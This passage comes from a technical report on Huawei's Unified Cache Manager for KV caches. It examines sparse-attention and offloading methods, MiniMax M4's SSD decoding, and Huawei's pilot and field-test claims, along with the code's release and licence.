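According to the documentation, this version's open-source release did not yet fully support offloading. Users could get faster attention from GSA, but they could not yet rely on it to free HBM for more requests.

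In a block of 128 tokens, one decisive token contributes less than 1% of the average, so the search can easily miss it. UCM's developers replaced the averages with hash codes, using the method from the HATA paper. They called the hash-based version *KVComp* in an early release and later gave it the GSA name.

HATA multiplies each key by a matrix and keeps only the signs of the 128 results, one bit each. These bits form a 16-byte code, while the key takes 256 bytes. At each decode step, the chip converts the query in the same way and counts how many bits differ between the query's code and each stored code. The keys with the fewest differences are the most likely to matter. The count gives little information about the exact attention score, but HATA only needs to rank the keys.

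The matrix has to put queries and their important keys close together. Gong and colleagues ran a few dozen texts through the model, computed the true scores and labelled the top 10% of keys for each query as matches. They then trained a separate matrix for each attention head on these examples, leaving the language model unchanged.

The HATA paper reports results on RULER, a benchmark of finding and combining facts in long texts. On texts of 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.68 with full attention and 80.57 when HATA limited it to reading 2,048 tokens per step, or 1.6% of the text. Quest, an earlier method that scores whole blocks of tokens, reached 72.55 with the same limit. HATA also made a single layer up to 7.2 times faster with eight requests of 32,000 tokens. According to the paper, it brings no significant speed-up for short prompts and few users.

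These results do not carry over directly to UCM, which selects whole blocks, whereas HATA selects single tokens. The sample settings for Qwen3-4B in the current UCM's *GSA* documentation also use a random matrix instead of a trained one. Random codes usually need many more bits to be equally reliable. MagicPIG, a method based on random hashing, uses about 1,500 bits per key and still scored only 55.51 in the RULER test. But GSA reads 30% of the blocks in most layers, which leaves far more room for mistakes than reading 1.6%. UCM's developers say that accuracy falls by less than 2% and that attention speeds up three to five times, but their table of supported models still has "xx" in the column for performance gain.

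### What the current version keeps

KVstar and ESA had disappeared from UCM's documentation by version 0.4.0, and the current index lists only GSA and CacheBlend under sparse attention. GSA has its own code for Ascend chips. As of July 2026, UCM's *Feature and Model Support Matrix* lists the Ascend 910B and 910C but not the newer 950DT, and marks GSA as working with several DeepSeek and Qwen models.

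The supported variant, GSAOnDevice, keeps the whole cache in HBM because its launch command sets the storage pipeline to "Empty". The chip reads less of the cache at each step, but this frees no memory for additional requests. The documentation lists lower peak HBM use through offloading as a benefit, but includes no example that turns offloading on.

GSA now saves HBM bandwidth instead of HBM capacity, and the saving is moderate. In the Qwen3-4B settings, 31 of the 36 layers read 30% of the blocks and the other five read all of them, so the average is about 40%. If QwQ-32B followed the same pattern, seven requests of 32,000 tokens would take about 28 milliseconds per step instead of 39. That would raise total throughput from 180 to about 250 tokens per second, well below the 750 that KVstar's design could reach in theory.

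UCM lists CacheBlend under sparse attention, but it shortens prefill and doesn't reduce the HBM that decode needs. It lets a stored passage be reused after different preceding text, which helps when a chatbot looks up several documents for each question. *CacheBlend* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) reuses most of the passage's stored keys and values and recompute only the tokens that depend most on the new context, 20% in UCM's example. vLLM's guide to UCM on Ascend servers lists both CacheBlend and GSA as features, but the support matrix doesn't break down support for either method by chip, and the published accuracy tests of hash-based GSA don't include one for the 910C.

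### Models trained for sparse attention

KVstar and GSA lose accuracy partly because they impose sparse attention on models trained with full attention. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp avoids this mismatch because DeepSeek trained it to use sparse attention. At each step, a small built-in indexer scores all earlier tokens and picks 2,048 of them. Software can move the other tokens' entries out of HBM without changing the answer, because the model would not have used them at that step.

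vLLM-Ascend has its own offloading for such models, separate from UCM. As vLLM's *Layerwise and Sparse KV Cache Offloading Design* explains, the full cache sits in the server's DRAM during decode. The NPU keeps the indexer's data and, for each layer, a small buffer of recently used entries. When the indexer has picked its tokens, the software checks which ones are already in the buffer and copies only the missing ones from DRAM.

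During prefill, by contrast, the chip spends long enough computing each layer that a whole layer's cache can be transferred in the meantime, so a few buffers can serve all the layers in turn. A model with 64 equal layers and four shared buffers would hold only a sixteenth of its main cache in HBM at a time. However, the design supports only models with this kind of built-in sparse attention, needs separate machines for prefill and decode, and relies on DRAM, which is also scarce.

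The best estimate of what such offloading gains comes from a paper by the Chinese internet company Baidu. *ESS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on GPUs. The system keeps the indexer's data in GPU memory, since it makes up only 16.8% of the cache and the indexer reads all of it at every step. The rest of the cache goes to DRAM, with a pool of recently used entries kept in GPU memory.

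The pool in HBM works because consecutive generation steps mostly pick the same KV cache entries. Entries missing from the pool were harder to fetch quickly, because each is only 656 bytes and they are scattered across memory. Ordinary copying fetched them at 0.79 GB/s, so the team wrote a new transfer program that reached 37 GB/s.

| Prompt length | Share of main cache on GPU | Batch size | Throughput (tokens/s) | Speed per user (tokens/s) |
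|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 100% | 52 | 9,648 | 23.2 |
| 32,000 | 21% | 160 | 16,348 | 12.8 |
| 128,000 | 100% | 13 | 3,669 | about 35 |
| 128,000 | 10% | 54 | 8,170 | 18.9 |

Throughput rises by 69% for the shorter prompts and 123% for the longer ones, but each user's answer arrives at little more than half the speed. (The paper prints 23.19 for the third row, apparently copied from the first, but its throughput and batch size give about 35.) All these numbers come from a simulator that Baidu built from measurements on real machines. Extra capacity lets the chip serve more users at once, roughly tripling the batch size in one case and quadrupling it in the other. Throughput grows by less because those users share the chip's bandwidth and processors.

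### MiniMax M4 on the Ascend 950DT

MiniMax went further in December 2026 by using SSDs during decoding. Its M4 model has 2.74 trillion parameters, uses 66 billion of them for each token, and accepts prompts of a million tokens, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). According to Chi and Xu's *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (2026), the company's founder, Yan Junjie, said that only about 0.2% of the data enters the calculation. For a full-length prompt, that would be about 2,000 tokens.

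MiniMax's own software, MFlashKV, fetches the selected blocks. According to 第一财经's *MiniMax开源 MFlashKV* (2026), M4 chooses the blocks for each layer two layers ahead, so the chip can keep computing while they arrive from a pool of SSDs. M4's selections are only two layers old, while KVstar and ESA had to use selections several tokens old.

According to MiniMax's figures in 快科技's *仅0.6%成本绕过HBM卡脖子 国产大模型MiniMax开源MFlashKV优化技术* (2026), throughput was 99.3% of that of a setup that keeps the whole cache in HBM, and the median time per token was 14.2 milliseconds. When the larger capacity of the SSDs let more requests run together, total output was 39% higher than with HBM alone.

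MiniMax also says that SSDs cut the cost by about 99.4%. That matches the prices per gigabyte that 快科技 quotes, $1.25 for SSD and $220 for HBM. The saving therefore applies to storing the cache, and the total cost of running M4 falls by much less.

On the 950DT, M4 generates 1,589 tokens per second per chip when each user gets 100 tokens per second, so each chip serves about 16 users. 中国宁波网's *全新模型发布 国产大模型迎来新突破* (2026), a reprint from a Xinhua newspaper, calls this three times the throughput of another Chinese model, Kimi-K3.1, on Nvidia's GB300, which has twice the 950DT's HBM. Downing reports more cautiously that M4 matches rival models on the GB300. Both comparisons reflect differences between the models as well as between the chips. The 14.2-millisecond figure must come from a different test, since it works out to only 70 tokens per second per user.

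Nothing in these accounts suggests that UCM was involved. MiniMax developed MFlashKV, and the Huawei engineer who spoke at MiniMax's event credited a plug-in mechanism that Huawei had contributed to vLLM. UCM's support matrix, which predates M4, lists the earlier MiniMax-M3 as unsupported. M4 is good evidence that SSDs can hold most of a KV cache during decode if the developers design the model for it, but not that UCM can do the same for models that others have already trained.

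### What stays in HBM

Even when offloading works perfectly, HBM still has to hold the selected part of the cache and often the data used to select it. With HATA's codes, the selection data takes about 260 MB for a 32,000-token prompt in QwQ-32B. The chip also has to read both the selected cache and the selection data quickly at every step.

The weights limit the speedup more, because none of these methods moves them. In the QwQ-32B example, reading the weights takes about 20 milliseconds per step, wherever the cache is stored. For a single user with a 32,000-token prompt, keeping only a quarter of the cache shortens the step from 23 to 21 milliseconds, which raises the maximum speed from 44 to 48 tokens per second.

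Large models need a lot of HBM just to hold their weights. At one byte per parameter, M4's weights would fill the memory of 20 Ascend 950DT chips. M4 uses only 66 billion parameters for each token, but different tokens use different parameters, so the chips have to keep all of them accessible.

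## What the pilots and field tests showed, and how the code was released

Huawei presented UCM in Shanghai on 12 August 2025, at a forum on AI in finance. According to 张 (2025), in *每Token成本显著降低 华为发布UCM技术破解AI推理难题*, the company claimed that UCM's prefix caching would cut the time to first token (TTFT) by up to 90%. It also said that sparse attention combined with tiered storage would raise throughput in tokens per second (TPS) by 2 to 22 times on long inputs, and that moving the cache of very long inputs to external storage would let a model work with about ten times as much text.

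### The conditions behind the launch claims

The launch reports give no model, chip, prompt length, hit rate or number of users for any of these figures. The closest thing to a condition is in TrendForce's summary of the Chinese press, where Huawei officials tie the 90% figure to multi-turn conversations and knowledge search, which both reuse a lot of text.

UCM's developers later added a similar limit to one of their own claims. The description on the Python package index, PyPI's *UCM*, gives a 3- to 10-fold reduction in latency "across various scenarios". The project's current front page, UCM's *Unified Cache Manager*, limits the same figure to cases with "substantial prefix repetition". vLLM's guide mentions an improvement in TTFT of up to eight times, or a cut of 87.5%, so the 90% figure is close to the developers' own best case.

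The throughput claim is harder to connect to the released code because the claim relies on sparse attention. According to UCM's *Quickstart-vLLM-Ascend*, users who build UCM from source must enable the sparse module themselves, and on Ascend it works only with vLLM versions 0.9.2 and 0.11.0. The guide has installation files for versions up to 0.20.2, so operators running newer versions get prefix caching without sparse attention.

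The larger context window has a similar problem. UCM includes ReRoPE, which lets a model take longer inputs than it saw in training by changing how it numbers the positions in a text, but ReRoPE doesn't run on Ascend chips. Offloading can make room for a longer cache but doesn't extend the range of positions a model can handle.

Huawei also presented a feature modelled on predictive typing. unwire.hk (2025) describes it as an index of phrases, built from a company's own data, that lets the model output several words at a time. The list on PyPI includes no similar feature, so the pilots may have used software that the public can't download.

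### What Huawei said and what the press added

张 reports that Huawei's executives talked about speed and cost. Xie Liming, a vice president of the storage business, named three problems financial firms have with inference: long inputs that don't run, slow answers when many people use the system, and money wasted on recomputing the KV cache. Li Guojie, the chief architect for AI storage, mentioned a shortage of memory on the chips, but 张 reports no remark about export controls.

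Jason Cao, who runs Huawei's digital finance business, said the main problems of inference are high latency and high costs, according to TrendForce. The newspaper Securities Times, which TrendForce cites, reported that leading foreign models generate about 200 tokens per second for a single user, while Chinese models usually generate fewer than 60. Prefix caching does little to close that gap. In the GLM-5.1 test in vLLM's guide, each user got about 15 tokens per second with or without UCM.

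Much of the talk about escaping the US controls came from the press. TrendForce took the point about HBM dependence from EETimes China, and Gizmochina (2025) called UCM a "timely workaround". But DIGITIMES Asia's *Huawei unveils AI software to boost inference* reports that Huawei itself aims to reduce China's dependence on HBM, so the company may have stated this aim outside the speeches that 张 covered.

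UCM is for inference only, and an Ascend chip running it still keeps the model's weights and the caches of active requests in HBM. The strongest claim, that the tool speeds up training as well as inference "without the use of HBM" (3DTested, 2025), is wrong about both training and HBM.

### The China UnionPay pilot

China UnionPay, the country's bank-card network, tried UCM on three tasks before the launch. Three accounts differ on the best known of these, "Voice of the Customer", in which a language model sorts customers' comments to find the most common problems.

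| Account | Time before | Time with UCM | Speed-up given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 张 | Not given | 10 seconds | 125 times |
| unwire.hk | More than 20 minutes | 10 seconds | 125 times |
| zhangxinyue | 600 seconds | Under 10 seconds | 50 times |

The first two are consistent, since 125 times 10 seconds is just under 21 minutes. The figures in zhangxinyue's *Huawei Debuts AI Inference Tech With China UnionPay* are inconsistent with them and with each other, because a drop from 600 seconds to under 10 is a speed-up of more than 60 times. UnionPay may have measured the task at two stages of the project or with two amounts of text, but none of the accounts explains the difference.

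UCM alone could hardly have produced any of these speed-ups. 张 credits the 125-fold figure to UCM together with "engineering means", a phrase that could cover almost anything. Huawei says UCM cuts the wait for the first token to as little as a tenth and raises throughput by up to 22 times. Even if UCM had made the whole task 22 times faster, the other engineering would have had to make it nearly six times faster again to reach 125.

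zhangxinyue also reports that the accuracy of the classification rose from under 10% to 80%. Prefix caching can't explain that, because it gives the model the same keys and values that it would have computed anyway, and sparse attention usually costs some accuracy. UnionPay probably changed the model, the instructions or the way it prepared the comments. Longer inputs might also have helped if the old system had to cut off part of the text. In any case, the pilot compared two whole systems, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from UCM.

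The accounts give less detail on the other two tasks, and no results for marketing planning. For the office assistant, unwire.hk reports that UCM supported inputs of more than 170,000 tokens. In QwQ-32B, the cache for an input of that length would take up about 45 GB, which fits in the 63 GB that the model's weights leave free on a dual-die Ascend 910. A single user could therefore run such an input without UCM, but would wait at least 16 seconds for prefill with each question about it.

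### Later use in finance and medicine

Banks have a stronger reason to store KV caches in 2026 than at the launch because they use far more tokens. 数智前线's *AI Coding，正在把存储推向前台* (2026) reports that China Merchants Bank was using 33 billion tokens a day by the end of May 2026, and that ICBC's token use had grown almost a hundredfold in two years.

The same column describes a software centre with 500 developers, where a coding task can run for three days. In a test with the model GLM-5.3-flash, a team of that size produced more than 800 TB of KV cache in three days, while HBM and DRAM together had room for only tens of terabytes. The system kept deleting old caches to make space, so the hit rate was just over 30%, even though 95% of the text in each round was old.

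数智前线 compares this with the prices of DeepSeek's V4-Flash model, which costs $0.14 per million input tokens, or $0.0028 if they are already cached. At those prices, raising the hit rate from 30% to 95% would cut the average price of a million input tokens from about 10 cents to 1 cent. A company that runs its own chips would save computing time instead, but would have to pay for the storage.

Huawei now also sells a broader "3+1" AI data platform. 环球网's *Agentic AI时代的存储破局* (2026) reports that the platform has more than 20 kinds of use and improves token throughput 2.2-fold. At one large hospital, the share of AI-assisted diagnostic reports that doctors accepted rose from 50% to 90%. As with UnionPay's accuracy, a faster cache is unlikely to have made the reports better, so this result is weak evidence of UCM's effect.

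### The China Mobile Hubei test

The most detailed field test came in June 2026 from China Mobile Hubei, a provincial branch of the mobile operator. Huawei's announcement, carried in Telecoms Chamber's *Huawei and China Mobile Hubei Complete China’s First Carrier Industry Validation* (2026), describes an Ascend A3 SuperPoD (a cluster of Ascend 910C chips) with OceanStor A800 storage, running vLLM-Ascend and UCM. The test ran on the operator's live network but used simulated inputs of 8,000 to 190,000 tokens. According to 快科技's *全国运营商首个！华为联合湖北移动完成AI推理加速现网测试* (2026), the throughput figures are per NPU card.

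| Model | Reduction in TTFT, all lengths | TPS gain, 64,000 tokens | TPS gain, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 26% to 62% | 58% | 78% |
| GLM-5.1 | 51% to 93% | 313% | 372% |

A gain of 372% means 4.7 times the original throughput. The smallest gain for GLM-5.1 was 56%. China Mobile Hubei's representative made a more cautious claim than the headline, citing an increase of more than 50% for AI agents and code generation.

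The announcement doesn't give the hit rate, the number of simultaneous requests, the length of the answers or the number of chips. It also omits the settings of the system without UCM, which can change the result a lot. In vLLM's test of the same model with 32,000-token prompts, UCM cut TTFT by 63% compared with recomputing everything, but by 52% compared with a cache in HBM.

The results suggest a very high hit rate. If the wait is proportional to the number of tokens the chip has to compute, a 93% reduction means the chip computed only about 7% of each prompt. That is plausible for a coding agent, but few ordinary chatbot questions repeat so much. A lower hit rate could also produce the same reduction if the system without UCM was so overloaded that requests spent most of their time queuing.

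The increase in throughput may look like evidence that UCM speeds up decode, but prefill alone can explain it. Suppose the chips originally spent 85% of their time on prefill, and UCM cut that part by 93%. The total time falls to

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.07 ≈ 0.21

of what it was, which raises throughput about 4.8 times without making a single decode step faster. A share of 85% is realistic for long prompts. In vLLM's test with 128,000-token prompts, requests without UCM spent 89% of their time waiting for the first token.

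In that test, with 80% of each prompt in storage, the average time to complete a request roughly halved at every prompt length, for example from 302 to 139 seconds at 128,000 tokens. If new requests kept replacing finished ones, the system would handle about twice as many in the same time. The Hubei gain for GLM-5.1 is much larger, probably because of a higher hit rate or a weaker baseline.

MiniMax M2.5 gained less than GLM-5.1, probably because it does less arithmetic for each token, which makes its cache cheaper to recompute.

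According to Zhangxinyue's launch report, Huawei promised UCM's gains "without major new hardware investments". In Hubei, however, UCM ran with a dedicated Huawei storage system. The Hubei announcement doesn't compare this setup with ordinary SSDs in the servers, or the cost of the storage with the cost of buying more NPUs.

No group independent of Huawei appears to have published a benchmark of UCM. The Hubei figures come from Huawei and its customer, and the large test in vLLM's guide used Huawei's chips and storage. The guide does include the test's commands and its method for filling the cache, so others with the same hardware could try a similar test.

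### From the September plan to the first package

Huawei said at the launch that it would open-source UCM in September 2025, starting in its ModelEngine developer community, and then contribute the code to the main inference engines. Some English reports misnamed the community. Gizmochina gave it as MindSpore, which is Huawei's framework for building and training models, and TrendForce wrote "MagicEngine", a literal translation of its Chinese name, 魔擎.

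The release seems to have been delayed. On 9 October 2025, *LLM推理提速* (数据存储前沿技术, 2025) still described UCM as about to become open source. PyPI's *recent updates for uc-manager* dates the first installable package, a test version of 0.1.0, to 17 November 2025, and the finished 0.1.0 to 2 December. The repository may have opened earlier. Version 0.5.0 followed on 14 May 2026.

Also in November, *Support Prefix Cache and P-D transfer use UCM(Unified Cache Manager)* (ygwpz, 2025) proposed adding UCM to the vLLM-Ascend project. vLLM-Ascend could already hold KV caches in memory pooled across several servers, but ygwpz argued for UCM on the grounds that such pools had limited capacity and poor persistence.

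The proposed change to vLLM-Ascend was small. It consisted of a user guide and a connector that passes requests to UCM, modelled on the one LMCache uses. The feedback period ended on 30 November. vLLM's documentation now includes the connector and a deployment guide, so Huawei has kept its promise to contribute to a mainstream engine, at least for Ascend. Most of UCM's code remains in its own package.

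### Licence and supported chips

UCM's licence is "MIT with additional conditions", and its PyPI page refers users to the LICENSE file for the conditions. The standard MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. Extra conditions can restrict some of those rights, so a company that wants to build UCM into a product can't assume it has all the standard MIT rights. If the conditions limit who may use the code or for what purpose, UCM doesn't meet the usual definition of open source.

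UCM's early *Quickstart* guide covered Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Atlas 800 A2 and A3 servers. The current support matrix adds Moore Threads' S5000 and MetaX's C500, and lists Nvidia's H100, H20, L40 and L20. The L40 and L20 use graphics memory instead of HBM, but UCM can run on them because prefix caching works with whatever memory the chip has.

Model support also varies by engine. UCM's prefix caching works with the recent models DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 on vLLM and vLLM-Ascend, but not on SGLang, another popular inference engine. It doesn't work with Kimi-K2.5 on any of the three.

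### Who develops and uses it

The public figures show an active project with a small following. In October 2026, SourcePulse's *unified-cache-management* page listed 341 GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. The project gained only two of those stars in the previous 30 days, while developers proposed 112 code changes. LMCache, by comparison, had about 12,000 stars.

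Stars are a poor measure of how much companies use software, especially when customers may get it from Huawei with a storage system. But so few stars and so many code changes suggest that a dedicated team does most of the work, rather than a wide community.

Some of that work ties UCM more closely to Huawei's products. A large recent addition, ModelEngine-Group's *Integrate ASU Store into UCM*, connects UCM to a new type of storage that can register the chip's own memory for transfers. This resembles the direct path between NPUs and SSDs in Huawei's OceanStor M900, although the description of the change doesn't name the M900. The Ascend developers have also added a UCM connector to MindIE, Huawei's software for serving models.

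Demand in China may still be at an early stage. A manager at a storage company told Leiphone in October 2026 that some North American customers were already buying more SSDs for KV caches, while Chinese orders were growing more slowly and most projects in China to store KV caches were still being planned.
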